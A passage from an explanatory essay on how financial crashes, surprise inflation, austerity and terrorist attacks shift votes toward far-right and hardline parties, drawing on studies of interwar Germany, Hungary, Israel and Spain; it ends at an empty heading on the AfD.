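Most of the difference probably comes from how the two calculations treat very large gains. If the far right rises from 2% to 2.2% in one country and from 20% to 34% in another, its average share rises from 11% to 18.1%. That is an increase of 65%, almost all of it due to the second country. A local projection instead averages the two proportional changes, which gives about 31 log points, or 37%. The raw averages therefore overstate what happens in a typical country if a few countries have enormous surges, as Germany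 and Italy did between the wars. Unlike the raw averages, the projections also control for growth and inflation, and the two cover slightly different sets of crises.

The 30% figure loosely describes the 32.8 log points in the table, which equal 39%. None of these figures is wrong, but applying them to a country where the far right already has a quarter of the vote goes well beyond the evidence.

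### How long the gains last

The far right's gains peak about five years after the start of the crisis and then shrink. After year eight they are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although the central estimate in year ten is still a gain of up to 20%.

Some readers took this as a forecast that populism would probably fade soon, including a columnist who cited the research in BloombergQuint's *Populism Will Probably Just Go Away Soon, So Relax*. In a 2018 Foreign Affairs article, *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*, Funke and his co-authors wrote that voting usually returns to normal after about five years but that "this time is different", because polarization and far-right voting were still high a decade after the crash.

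Vote shares for right-wing populist parties have remained high. Kenworthy (2025), in *The right-wing populist challenge*, puts their average in rich, long-standing democracies at 5% in the 2000s and 14% in the first half of the 2020s. If the earlier pattern had held, the effects of the 2008 crash should have faded by about 2018. Either this crash had unusually lasting effects or something else has driven much of the later rise. Other possible causes include the 2015 refugee crisis, the pandemic and the inflation that followed it. The cross-country averages cannot separate these causes.

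*Ten years after Lehman*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, makes the bolder claim that it is hard to find a country that had a severe banking crisis in 2007–2009 and no populist surge. This may be true if left-wing populists count. Ireland had one of the most expensive banking collapses in Europe, but no far-right party entered its parliament in the following decade. More importantly, populists also surged in countries whose banks survived. Poland avoided even a recession in 2009 and elected the nationalist Law and Justice party in 2015. The True Finns rose from 4.1% of the vote in 2007 to 19.1% in 2011, although Finnish banks came through 2008 fairly well. A dominant issue in the 2011 election was whether to help rescue Portugal, so a crisis in one country may have won votes for the far right in another.

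### How far to trust the estimates

The far-right results are based on much less data than the full database of 103 crises and 827 elections, because they exclude crises before 1919 and during the world wars. Many of the remaining crises happened together, in the early 1930s and in 2008, so the study contains far fewer independent events than crises. The regressions also use one observation per country per year, repeating the previous election's vote share in years without an election.

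The general rise of the far right may explain some of the gain that Funke and colleagues attribute to crises, because they compare each country with its own average but do not subtract what was happening in other countries in the same year. Two findings suggest that this trend does not explain the whole gain. The results hold when they leave out both the Great Depression and the 2007–08 crisis. They also find little change in the far-right vote after normal recessions, when a general upward trend should raise it too.

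They coded Italy's Five Star Movement, which won 25.5% of the vote in 2013, as far left, though its programme mixed ideas from the left and the right. This choice cannot explain why they found no far-left gain after crises, because it added votes to the far left.

The closest thing to an update is *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes* (Federle, Mohr and Schularick, 2024), though it is not an independent replication because Schularick worked on both papers. It extends the party data to 2023 and examines how the vote changed from one election to the next in 18 countries, after removing any change that all the countries shared in a given year. By this method, a financial crisis adds about 1.6 points to the combined vote of extremist and populist parties on the left and right. The earlier post-war estimate was 3.8 points for the far right alone.

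The two estimates measure different things, but one would expect the later estimate to be smaller if the earlier one partly reflected the general trend. The later estimate could also be too small, because when a crash hits nearly every country at once, as in 2008, removing the changes they share also removes part of the crash's effect, as in the example of Alder and Birch.

Neither study can prove that crashes cause far-right gains, since bad government may cause both. Funke and his co-authors caution that the "treatment" in their regressions need not be causal.

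Other researchers also think ordinary downturns do political damage. According to Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism* (2015), Markus Brückner and Hans Peter Grüner found that each percentage point of lost growth added about a point to the vote for right-wing or nationalist parties in rich countries between 1970 and 2002. On that estimate, a recession that takes growth from 2% to −1% would add 3 points, several times what Funke and his co-authors found for a normal post-war recession. Yann Algan, Sergei Guriev, Elias Papaioannou and Evgenia Passari studied 220 regions in 26 European countries after 2008. In ProMarket, they report that rising unemployment strongly increased the vote for parties outside the mainstream, especially populist ones, and that trust in political institutions fell at the same time. If voters are reacting to unemployment, a crash may do more political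 damage than a normal recession mainly because it destroys more jobs.

### Why a banking crash might be different

Blame is the most obvious explanation. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *The political aftermath of financial crises*, suggest that voters see an oil shock or a war as an excusable cause of hardship, but a banking crash as the result of bad policy and favouritism. Governments then usually rescue the banks, which offends even people who lost nothing, because the state can spend billions on the institutions that caused the trouble while voters are losing their jobs.

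A financial crash also sets borrowers against lenders, because someone has to bear the loss on loans that can't be repaid. Banks want full repayment, borrowers want relief, and taxpayers don't want to bail out either. Other recessions also leave people in debt, but seldom so many at once.

Crashes also leave most people worse off, whereas trade and automation put some workers out of a job but lower prices for everyone else, according to an article on VoxEU. The anger after a crash can therefore spread well beyond a few industrial towns.

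None of this explains why the right should gain more than the left, which has been criticising bankers for much longer. In Foreign Affairs, Funke and his co-authors argue that the right is more willing to offer scapegoats, such as immigrants, China or the European Union, while the left has traditionally been internationalist. The left may also struggle because a crash leaves governments short of money, which makes promises of generous welfare hard to believe, whereas keeping foreigners out costs little to promise. If so, the left should do better after crashes in countries that can still borrow cheaply.

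### Swiss franc mortgages in Hungary

*Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism* (Gyöngyösi and Verner, 2020) examines the conflict between debtors and creditors in Hungary and the rise of Jobbik, a far-right party that once had a paramilitary wing. The far right's vote share rose from 2.2% in 2006 to 16.7% in 2010.

In 2000 the Hungarian government began to subsidise mortgages in forints, the national currency. The scheme became expensive, and the government cut it back in 2004. Foreign banks then offered cheaper loans in other currencies, mostly Swiss francs. The foreign-currency share of household debt rose from 5% in 2004 to 66% in September 2008. Between then and the election of April 2010, the forint lost 23% of its value against the franc. People who earned forints and owed francs now owed much more in forints, while neighbours with forint loans did not.

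This is close to a natural experiment because the type of loan depended largely on when someone had borrowed. A family that bought a home in 2003 probably had a subsidised forint loan, while a similar family that bought in 2006 probably had a franc loan. Neither could easily have foreseen the forint's fall, since professional forecasters expected a stable exchange rate.

Gyöngyösi and Verner used a version of difference-in-differences to compare 3,475 postal districts with different shares of foreign-currency loans. They adjusted for characteristics such as income and education, since districts with more of these loans were poorer and less educated. They also checked that the far-right vote had moved in parallel in high- and low-exposure districts before the crisis. An unexpected increase in debt equal to 10% of annual income raised the far-right vote by 1.6 to 3.0 points. By their preferred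 estimate, the debt shock accounts for 3 points of the far right's rise, about a fifth of the total. Gyöngyösi gives a slightly higher share, about 25%, in the International Economic Association's *Featured economist, June 2024* (2024).

The far right gained more in districts where more foreign-currency borrowers defaulted, but defaults on forint loans did not predict any gain. This suggests that financial distress alone was not enough to radicalise people. The two kinds of default probably had different effects because Jobbik offered help to foreign-currency debtors. In 2010 it promised them several kinds of relief, when other parties were vague or did not mention them, and its members of parliament were more likely than others to speak of "credit victims".

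Voters in exposed districts did not turn to other anti-establishment parties or cast more blank ballots, which they might have done if they had lost faith in politics generally. Nor were they more likely to back the anti-migrant side in a 2016 referendum on EU refugee quotas. In MIT News, Verner says that Jobbik attracted middle-class mortgage holders who otherwise would probably not have voted for the far right. These voters seem to have chosen an extremist party for its mortgage policy, either despite the rest of its programme or without caring much about it.

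This fits poorly with Hoffer's picture of frustrated people seeking a new identity and with Stenner's picture of authoritarians provoked by disorder. It also suggests that mainstream parties could have kept some of these voters by promising debt relief earlier. After 2010, Fidesz adopted several of Jobbik's relief schemes, along with other policies from its programme. But the effect of the debt shock persisted through later elections, so the relief may have come too late. John Ahlquist and colleagues, whom Gyöngyösi and Verner cite, found that in Poland, too, distressed foreign-currency borrowers were more likely to support a right-wing populist party that promised them a generous settlement.

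The crisis may also have contributed to the other four-fifths of Jobbik's rise, because a difference-in-differences estimate leaves out reactions common to all districts, such as anger at the recession or the government. Some of the rise had other sources, and researchers have pointed to corruption in the mainstream parties and hostility to Roma.

### Inflation and falling wages

Inflation hurts almost everyone at once, and most people notice it every week. Federle and his co-authors asked whether extremist and populist parties gain from *unexpected* inflation, measured as actual inflation minus the forecast from the year before. If forecasters expected 3% and prices rose by 8%, the surprise was 5 percentage points. People can build expected inflation into wage claims and savings decisions, but unexpected inflation cuts the value of a wage they have already agreed.

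One study added up the gaps between actual and forecast inflation over each parliamentary term before 365 elections held between 1948 and 2023. A total gap of 10 percentage points above forecast raised the combined vote share of extremist and populist parties by about 1.7 percentage points, or 15%, after allowing for the actual rate of inflation. The same researchers estimate a roughly equal effect for a financial crisis. Better-than-forecast growth appeared to lower these parties' vote share, though that estimate was less certain.

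These results weaken the claim that financial crises are politically unique among economic shocks. A ten-point surprise is large, but smaller surprises over several years, during the 1970s or after the pandemic, could add up to it.

The effect of surprise inflation seems to depend on wages. The Kiel Institute's *Inflation shocks strengthen extremist and populist parties in elections*, a press release about Federle and colleagues' study, reports that a 10-point inflation surprise adds 2.8 points to the radical vote when real wages grow more slowly than is normal for the country, and 1.3 points when they do not. Only the first figure is statistically significant in the study, and the gap between the two could be due to chance, because each has a standard error of about a point. The evidence from protests is somewhat firmer. When wage growth was weak, each point of surprise inflation went with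 nearly 8% more demonstrations, and the difference from periods of strong wage growth was statistically significant.

*Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts*, a study of American counties between 2021 and 2024, also points to wages. Falling real wages predicted the Republican vote, but higher inflation itself did not. However, the Republicans were the main opposition to a Democratic president, and in a two-party system it is hard to tell whether their gains came from support for radical politics or from ordinary protest against the government.

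The wage results suggest that governments can limit the political damage from inflation by protecting purchasing power, even if they cannot stop prices from rising. They are also consistent with what happened in Hungary, where debtors lost spending money through no choice of their own and had no time to prepare.

### Austerity

Governments often cut spending or raise taxes after a crash because bank rescues and lost revenue have increased their debts. Voters may then be reacting more to the cuts than to the crash.

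Britain is the most famous case. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), the economist Thiemo Fetzer studied the welfare cuts that began in 2010, using election results and repeated surveys of the same people. Support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more among the people and places most exposed to the cuts. He concluded that Remain might have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts. The vote was so close that the cuts, like Chinese imports, could have changed the result while explaining only a small part of the Leave vote.

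The pattern extends beyond Britain. Economists who compared 124 regions in eight European countries, using more than 200 elections between 1980 and 2015, found that spending cuts tended to coincide with more votes for extreme parties. Regions of the same country share a government, a currency and national news, so differences in how they vote are easier to connect to local cuts.

In *Does Austerity Cause Polarization?* (2023), Evelyne Hübscher, Thomas Sattler and Markus Wagner studied whole countries and measured polarization by how widely votes were spread between left-wing and right-wing parties. An average austerity package, worth 1.9% of GDP, raised polarization by 0.036, slightly more than the typical increase between two elections (0.028) but only about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also added about 1.3 percentage points to the vote share of parties outside the mainstream, and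 a large package added 2.9.

The polarization result depends on how researchers measure party positions. A political scientist who reran the analysis with four other measures, including expert surveys and election manifestos, found a smaller positive effect each time, and none was significant at the 5% level. Hübscher and her co-authors replied that most of these measures change as parties change their programmes. If mainstream parties move towards each other while voters leave them for the fringes, the two movements partly cancel out, and the measure misses the shift among voters. They had used fixed positions to avoid this. That is a good reason, but the effect also fell just short of significance with the one alternative measure that kept positions fixed. Both sides think austerity very likely increases polarization, and they disagree mainly about how much.

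If they are right, the 30% figure for financial crises includes some of the effect of governments' later decisions. Funke and his co-authors controlled for growth and inflation in their main estimates, but not for spending cuts. The far right's gains peak around the fifth year, and by then governments have usually decided who will pay for the crash.

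## The Great Depression in Germany and elsewhere

Germany went through a deep recession, a banking crash and harsh austerity within about three years, and its democracy ended soon afterwards. Industrial output fell by 40% from peak to trough, and about a third of the workforce had no job by early 1933. The table shows the Nazi Party's election results alongside the number of registered unemployed.

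| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Registered unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | under 3% | 1.4 million (average for the year) |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 3.0 million |
| July 1932 | 37.4% | 5.4 million |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 5.4 million |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 5.6 million |

The Nazi vote rose with unemployment until July 1932, from under 3% in 1928 to 37%. Slow cultural change alone can hardly explain such a fast rise. The party's small vote in 1928 is also evidence against the popular belief that the hyperinflation of 1923 drove voters to Hitler.

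The Nazis lost two million votes between the July and November 1932 elections, although unemployment was about the same. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) estimates that most of these voters stayed at home. The March 1933 result is a poor guide to how voters reacted to the slump, because Hitler was already chancellor and his police and stormtroopers were arresting and beating opponents.

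### How Hitler became chancellor

Hitler took office on 30 January 1933, twelve weeks after the November setback. The Weimar constitution let the president, Paul von Hindenburg, choose the chancellor. The Nazis and Communists had together held more than half the seats in parliament since July 1932, so the other parties could not form a majority, and governments relied on Hindenburg's emergency decrees.

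Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor in August 1932 and again in November. The chancellor he had appointed in June, the conservative aristocrat Franz von Papen, had so little support that parliament voted against him by 512 to 42. In December Hindenburg replaced Papen with General Kurt von Schleicher. Papen wanted to return to power, and on 4 January 1933 he secretly met Hitler in Cologne. Over the next few weeks they worked out a coalition with Hitler as chancellor and Papen as his deputy. Hindenburg's son Oskar and his state secretary, Otto Meissner, joined the talks and came to support the plan. Schleicher asked Hindenburg to dissolve parliament and postpone new elections, and resigned when Hindenburg refused. Papen assured the president that conservatives could control Hitler, because only two other Nazis would sit in the cabinet.

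The slump helps explain why the Nazis had so many seats, but not why Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933. He had already refused twice, and by then the party was losing votes and short of money. Bermeo's emphasis on elites fits this episode well, even though she treats Germany as an exception in how far ordinary voters moved toward extremist parties.

### The failure of Danatbank

Nordwolle, a large textile firm, went bankrupt in the summer of 1931. It owed Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, an amount equal to 80% of the bank's equity. Danatbank failed in July, depositors rushed to withdraw their savings from other banks too, and the government declared a bank holiday.

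Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, collected data on bank branches and on links between firms and banks to test whether the places that depended most on Danatbank turned to the Nazis. Because they had no records of individual loans, they used a 1929 handbook that named the banks paying out dividends for 5,610 companies, a job firms usually gave to their main lender. They counted a city as exposed if it had a Danatbank branch, or if firms linked to the bank owned an above-average share of local company assets. By this measure, 46% of the 209 cities were exposed.

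Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city, and by 2.9 points more in cities exposed to the failed bank than in comparable unexposed ones. The Nazi vote had moved in parallel in the two groups at earlier elections, and unemployment had risen at a similar rate in both until the bank failed. These similarities make it fairly convincing that the failure caused the difference.

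The local effect explains only a small part of the Nazi rise. An extra 2.9 points in 46% of cities would add about 1.3 points to the average, or 8% of the 17.2-point gain. The bank's failure may also have won the Nazis votes everywhere, but, as with Alder and Birch, a comparison between cities cannot detect this. The bank failed in July 1931, so its failure also cannot explain the party's first breakthrough ten months earlier.

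Exposure to Danatbank added 6.0 points to the Nazi vote in cities where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, but only 1.9 points in other cities. The 6.0 estimate is imprecise because it is based on just 44 cities, but Doerr and colleagues found a similar contrast between cities with and without a history of pogroms. The Nazis were generally stronger to begin with in cities with an antisemitic past, but without exposure to Danatbank they did not clearly gain more there than elsewhere, so it seems to have taken the bank failure to widen the gap.

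Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him personally for the crisis. Dresdner Bank, which failed at about the same time, also had Jewish managers, but the press rarely connected them with the crisis. City incomes fell about 7 percentage points more where either bank was present than elsewhere, but only Danatbank's presence was associated with extra Nazi votes. Lost income seems to account for no more than a tenth of the Danatbank effect. Hardship also mattered in its own right, since the Nazis gained somewhat more where incomes fell further. But voters in Danatbank cities seem to have responded mainly to the Nazis' claims about who was to blame, whereas Jobbik won over Hungarian borrowers by promising debt relief.

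### Brüning's austerity

Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut civil servants' pay, pensions and unemployment benefits and raised taxes while the economy was shrinking. Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, studied a thousand districts and a hundred cities over the four elections from 1930 to 1933. The Nazis did better where spending cuts and tax rises were larger. These places also had higher death rates, which suggests that austerity seriously harmed people's lives as well as their finances.

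Galofré-Vilà and colleagues also compared pairs of neighbouring districts on either side of a border where policy differed, and austerity was still associated with more support for the Nazis. Neighbouring districts tend to have similar local economies, so this comparison helps address the possibility that the places in the worst trouble had to cut the most and might have turned to the Nazis anyway. Austerity and the bank failure also seem to have had separate effects, because the Danatbank study compares cities within the same state or province, and the states carried out much of the austerity.

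Historians disagree about whether Brüning could have avoided the cuts. Knut Borchardt argued that the gold standard, which fixed the value of the mark, left him little alternative. If so, the cuts were part of the slump, and one cannot blame them separately for the Nazi gains. But Germany left the gold standard in all but name in July 1931, and Brüning went on cutting for most of another year.

### Why the unemployed and the working poor voted differently

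King and colleagues conclude that Germans who lost their jobs mostly turned to the Communists, and in Protestant areas also to the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among those the researchers call the working poor, who had work but earned much less than before. This group includes shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers, domestic workers and people helping in a family business.

One explanation for why some voters chose the Communists and others the Nazis is self-interest. The Communists promised to help the unemployed directly and favoured common ownership, which appealed to people with little property. A shopkeeper with few customers could not be laid off and had no use for unemployment benefits. He wanted to keep his shop, and he wanted a recovery, cheap credit and protection from big business, all of which the Nazis promised. After the Nazis published a detailed farm programme in March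 1930, their support among agricultural workers in Protestant areas rose steeply. In Catholic areas, many domestic and farm workers stayed with the Catholic Centre Party, which had close ties to the Church and its local welfare networks.

Nobody can check these conclusions directly, because the ballot was secret and only district totals survive. Researchers have to infer how individuals voted from those totals, which is called ecological inference. The totals limit the possible answers. If a district had 1,000 voters, 300 of them self-employed, and 800 people voted Nazi, then at least 100 of the self-employed must have voted Nazi, because only 200 people voted for someone else. King and colleagues calculated such limits for 681 districts and then used a statistical model to estimate the most likely values within them.

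Some of the results are hard to believe. The model estimates that more than 90% of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment supported the Nazis in July 1932, when 31% of all eligible voters did. In Catholic areas with high unemployment, the self-employed appear to have voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, which King and his co-authors admit they cannot explain. The broad contrast between the unemployed and the working poor is more credible than the exact figures, and it resembles what Georgiadou and colleagues found about unemployed voters in recent European elections.

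The same research suggests that about half of the people in Protestant areas who had not voted or had voted for a small party in 1930 chose the Nazis in July 1932. Almost no Communists did. This fits Bermeo's point about new voters, although the figures do not separate former non-voters from supporters of small parties.

### Clubs and Nazi recruitment

Besides discontent, a party needs members to canvass and organise meetings. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) measured the density of clubs and associations, including bowling clubs, choirs and animal breeders' societies, in 229 German towns and cities. Where density was one standard deviation higher, people joined the Nazi Party at least 15% faster, and towns where more people joined went on to give it more votes. This was probably because party members could recruit others in their clubs. The findings are nearly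 the opposite of an older view, inspired by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and others, that extremist movements appeal most to isolated people on the margins of society.

According to UCLA Anderson Review, the link was small and insignificant within Prussia, which had a relatively stable state government, but highly significant in unstable states elsewhere. This suggests that a stable government could prevent clubs from becoming recruiting grounds.

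The economic historians Timothy Guinnane and Philip Hoffman dispute both the finding about stable governments and *Persecution Perpetuated*, a 2012 study in which Voigtländer and Voth linked pogroms at the time of the Black Death to antisemitism in the same towns six centuries later. The second dispute also matters for the Danatbank study, which uses the same record of earlier pogroms.

In *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, Satyanath and colleagues accuse their critics of trying one combination of methods and subsamples after another until the results stopped being significant. They also describe the finding about political stability as a small part of their argument, although their original abstract introduced it with the word "crucially".

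The reply about the older pogroms is partly convincing. When Bavaria is left out, as in one of the critics' tests, rioters still damaged or destroyed the synagogue in 1938 in 95% of the towns that had a pogrom in 1349, against 80% of the others. But the estimated effect on the Nazi vote in 1928 falls from 1.4 points to 0.7 and is no longer statistically significant. The researchers write that the coefficients "barely change", which is not true of this one. Their evidence that old hatreds predicted later violence is therefore stronger than their evidence that those hatreds predicted early Nazi votes.

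### Which countries turned to extremists

Even if these results are right, they concern only Germany. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examines 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. It measures the vote for "anti-system" parties, mostly fascist or communist, that wanted to overthrow the political system. Their average vote rose from under 4% at the last election before the Depression to almost 11% at their best result afterwards. Using the best later result exaggerates the typical gain, and the average hides large differences between countries. Anti-system parties stayed small in Ireland and Norway. In Romania the extreme right rose from almost nothing to a large vote, while in neighbouring Bulgaria the Communists gained most.

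Germany was the most extreme case. By their count, its anti-system vote rose from roughly 13% in 1928 to almost 60% in November 1932. The Nazis and Communists together won 50% in the 1932 election, so that year's figure seems to include Alfred Hugenberg's nationalists, whom the 1928 figure appears to leave out. If both figures counted the same parties, the increase would be smaller but still very large.

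The extreme right did better where the economy had grown less over several years, not just one or two. This may be why the Nazis kept growing between 1930 and mid-1932, as people used up their savings and lost hope that the next government would do better. The researchers found no equally clear link for the extreme left, even though many at the time saw the Depression as a crisis of capitalism. Funke and colleagues found the same contrast in their long-run averages.

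Three conditions made a slump more dangerous. The first was a short history of democracy, especially in countries that had not been democratic before 1914. People there had less reason to believe that an elected government could recover from failure. The second was defeat in the First World War, which left resentment over lost territory and reparations for nationalists to exploit. The third was an electoral system that let small parties into parliament easily. Germany met all three conditions, and its electoral system gave the Nazis 12 seats in 1928. A 5% threshold would have kept them out that year, but not in 1930, when they won more than 15% of the vote.

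Two popular explanations of the German case have less support. Religious divisions made no systematic difference across countries. A powerful landowning class like the Prussian Junkers did not either, since the gap between countries with and without such a class disappears when Germany is excluded.

It is hard to tell how much each condition mattered, because they often occurred together. Most of the countries defeated in 1918 also had little experience of democracy, and 28 countries are too few to separate the two effects with confidence.

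### The United States and Sweden

The United States is the best evidence that a deep slump and a banking crash are not enough to destroy a democracy. Doerr and colleagues call it the only other major industrial country with a decline comparable to Germany's. Thousands of American banks failed, and about a quarter of workers were unemployed in 1933. Yet in the 1932 presidential election, the Communist candidate won only 0.3% of the vote, while Franklin Roosevelt, a mainstream Democrat, won 57%.

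American voters who wanted to punish President Herbert Hoover could turn to the Democrats, a large opposition party that had not held the presidency since 1921. German voters had no such option, because most of the moderate parties had served in government during the 1920s and the largest of them, the Social Democrats, had tolerated Brüning's government as the lesser evil. The Nazis could claim that they had never had a chance to govern.

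Roosevelt also acted quickly. He closed the banks for inspection in his first week, and his government later insured deposits and employed millions of people on public works. It was already hard for a new party to succeed in American elections, because it had to finish first in a state or district to win anything. In 1936, a party backed by the radio preacher Charles Coughlin, who attacked bankers and later turned openly antisemitic, won only about 2% of the vote.

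Other scholars explain the difference between Germany and the United States by culture or constitutional design. King and colleagues cite Sidney Verba and Kay Lehman Schlozman, who thought that belief in individual effort and optimism about the future kept Americans from radical politics, and Roger Myerson, who attributed the difference to flaws in the Weimar constitution. Comparing two countries cannot show which explanation is right, because they differed in other ways too. The United States was an old democracy and had been on the winning side in the First World War.

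Sweden is a more useful comparison because it shared some of Germany's weaknesses. It used proportional representation, and women had first voted in a national election only in 1921. In 1931 soldiers shot dead five people during a labour dispute at Ådalen, and the following year the collapse of Ivar Kreuger's match and finance empire shook the banks. But Sweden had stayed neutral in the First World War, and its slump was milder than Germany's. It also left the gold standard in September 1931, which made its exports cheaper and probably did more for the recovery than anything its politicians did later.

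Sweden's Social Democrats formed a minority government after the 1932 election. In May 1933 they made a deal, known as the "cow trade", with the Farmers' League, a rural party. The government would support farm prices, and the League would vote for public works at normal wages. The deal gave the government a majority and gave farmers and unemployed workers a reason to support the same policy. In Germany these groups had moved towards opposite extremes. Trade unions there had proposed a public works programme for a million people in early 1932, but the German Social Democratic leaders were lukewarm, partly because they feared inflation. The Nazis campaigned on their own job-creation programme that summer and more than doubled their vote, whereas Swedish Nazi parties never won a seat in parliament.

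## Terrorist attacks and the vote for hardliners

After a terrorist attack, unlike in an economic slump, voters can blame an enemy other than their own government. They may rally behind the government or want a harder line against the attackers, whoever is in power. The two reactions look the same when hardliners already govern, as in Orbán's Hungary. They are easier to tell apart in Israel and Spain, which suffered attacks for decades under both left-wing and right-wing governments.

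### Attacks and rockets in Israel

The Israeli left and right differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians and much less over the economy. The right bloc, traditionally more reluctant to give up territory, includes the large Likud party along with religious and nationalist parties. Its voters are therefore supporting hardliners, but usually not extremists.

Because attacks struck different places before different elections, *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (Berrebi and Klor, 2008) could compare how the vote changed in localities that suffered an attack and in those that did not. An attack in the three months before an election raised the right bloc's share of the local two-bloc vote by 1.35 percentage points. Deaths closer to election day had a larger effect.

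Berrebi and Klor report that the right gained from attacks whichever party was in office. If voters had simply been rallying behind the government, attacks under a left-wing prime minister should have helped the left.

Deaths elsewhere in the country also affected the vote, but not always in the same direction as local deaths. In left-leaning localities, a local death increased support for the right, whereas deaths elsewhere increased support for the left. Most localities never suffered an attack, so Berrebi and Klor conclude that terrorism polarized the electorate. Left-wing voters may have seen distant attacks as further proof that Israel needed a peace agreement, but thought more about their own safety when an attack was nearby.

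People may also react to a threat before anyone near them is hurt. Militants in Gaza have fired rockets at southern Israel since 2001, and the rockets' range has grown. A town might be out of range at one election and within range at the next, for reasons unrelated to its politics. Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014), in *Terrorism and Voting*, used this as a natural experiment and found that the right's vote share was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in localities within range. This may exceed Berrebi and Klor's estimate because people within range live with the threat for years. Getmansky and Zeitzoff's estimate would be too high, though, if something else, such as anger at Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza, was moving nearby towns to the right at the same time.

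Turkish voters seem to have reacted similarly to attacks by the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). *Terrorism, Political Opinions, and Election Outcomes* (Peri, Rees and Smith, 2020) cites a study that linked the deaths of soldiers and police officers to more votes for right-wing parties in the 1991 and 1995 elections.

### Voting for the right while conceding more

Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does terrorism work?*, found that terrorist attacks made Jewish Israelis in the area more willing to give up territory for peace, especially in groups that traditionally leaned right. The attacks also made people more likely to vote for right-wing parties. The study used surveys taken before six elections between 1988 and 2006, and compared 18 subdistricts as the level of local violence rose and fell.

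Both results can hold if the parties also change their positions. Likud went from claiming sovereignty over the occupied territories to declaring that it would give some of them up for peace. Suppose positions range from 0 (give up all the territory) to 10 (give up none). The left-wing party is at 2, the right-wing party at 9 and a voter at 5, so the voter is closer to the left-wing party. After a series of attacks, the voter moves to 4.5 and the right-wing party to 6. The voter is now more willing to concede territory, but is only 1.5 from the right-wing party and 2.5 from the left-wing one. A researcher who looked only at votes would record a turn towards hardliners and miss that the hardliners had become more willing to concede territory.

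Another explanation, which does not require the parties to move, is that some voters want concessions but trust a tough leader to negotiate them.

Attacks made people more accommodating only up to a certain level of violence, beyond which further attacks made them less so. Violence passed that level in seven of Gould and Klor's 102 combinations of subdistrict and election year. Only one of the seven, Jerusalem in 2003, had enough violence to reduce support for concessions overall. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was far deadlier than anything in these data, so the results are a poor guide to its effects.

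The wording of the survey question about territory also changed over the years. This probably doesn't explain the findings, because Gould and Klor compared people who answered the same question in the same year, and the results were similar for periods when the wording stayed the same. Willingness to concede territory rose nationally from 39% in 1988 to 57% in 2006, but local comparisons cannot show how much of that increase was due to terrorism.

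Gould and Klor conclude that terrorism can be an effective strategy, but political scientists are divided on this. Robert Pape credited terrorists with significant policy changes in six of eleven campaigns, while Max Abrahms examined 28 groups and found that they achieved their political goals only 7% of the time. Even where attacks make the public more willing to concede, the government may not make concessions.

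### Governments in Spain

The Basque separatist group ETA killed 820 people between 1968 and 2009. In *Voters rally around the incumbent in the aftermath of terrorist attacks*, Falcó-Gimeno, Muñoz and Pannico (2025) matched the dates of attacks in Spain by ETA and other groups with the dates of a state institute's opinion polls. They found 93 attacks between 1988 and 2005 that made the front page of the newspaper *El País* while a poll was under way. They then compared people interviewed just before an attack with people interviewed just after it.

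After a terrorist attack in Spain, support for the governing party rose by about 4 percentage points in the region where the attack took place, and support for the opposition fell by about 3. Support for both barely changed in the rest of the country. Attacks on civilians had the largest effect, while attacks on soldiers and police officers had none, which suggests that people turned to the government when they felt personally threatened.

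However, almost all of the increase occurred when the conservative People's Party was in office. Attacks under Socialist governments did little or nothing for the Socialists, and voters did not generally move towards right-wing parties either. A Spanish government seems to have benefited from an attack mainly when it also had a reputation for toughness. In Israel, by contrast, the right gained even in opposition. Spanish voters faced a different choice, since both main parties opposed ETA and had at times tried to negotiate with it.

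The timing of an attack matters too. In earlier work from 2023, Falcó-Gimeno and his co-authors found that governments gained from attacks shortly before an election but lost votes in the affected areas when the attacks came long before it. This may help explain why a study of more than 800 elections in 115 countries, cited by Peri and colleagues, found that terrorism made the cabinet more likely to be replaced.

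### The Madrid bombings

The 2004 Madrid train bombings do not fit this pattern. On 11 March, Islamist terrorists killed more than 190 people on commuter trains, three days before Spain's general election. The People's Party had led in most polls but lost to the Socialists by about 38% to 43%.

The economist José García Montalvo tested whether the bombings had caused the defeat. Spaniards living abroad had already voted when the bombs went off, so he used them as a control group. He compared the change in their votes since earlier elections with the change among voters in Spain, and concluded that the bombings contributed to the Socialist victory. This is difference-in-differences again, with emigrants in place of Birch. The comparison is imperfect because emigrants may follow a campaign less closely and react less to its final week.

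It also cannot separate the bombings from the government's response to them, since both came after the emigrants had voted. The government blamed ETA within hours and kept calling it the main suspect as evidence against Islamists accumulated. An ETA attack would have drawn attention to an issue on which the People's Party looked strong. An Islamist attack reminded voters that the government had supported the invasion of Iraq, which a large majority of Spaniards opposed. By election day many people suspected that ministers were misleading them to win votes.

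Brody's view that rallies depend on a lack of criticism fits this case well, because the government's account of the attack was discredited within three days. If the election had taken place on 12 March, the result might have been different.

Researchers disagree about how much the bombings changed voters' opinions. Peri and colleagues cite Valentina Bali, who agrees with Montalvo that the attack helped the opposition win, and Ignacio Lago and José Ramón Montero, who concluded that it did not change Spaniards' electoral preferences. Turnout could reconcile these findings. It was about 7 percentage points higher than in 2000, and if many of the additional voters already disliked the government but would otherwise have stayed at home, the bombings could have decided the election without changing many opinions.

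### Right-wing attacks and the AfD

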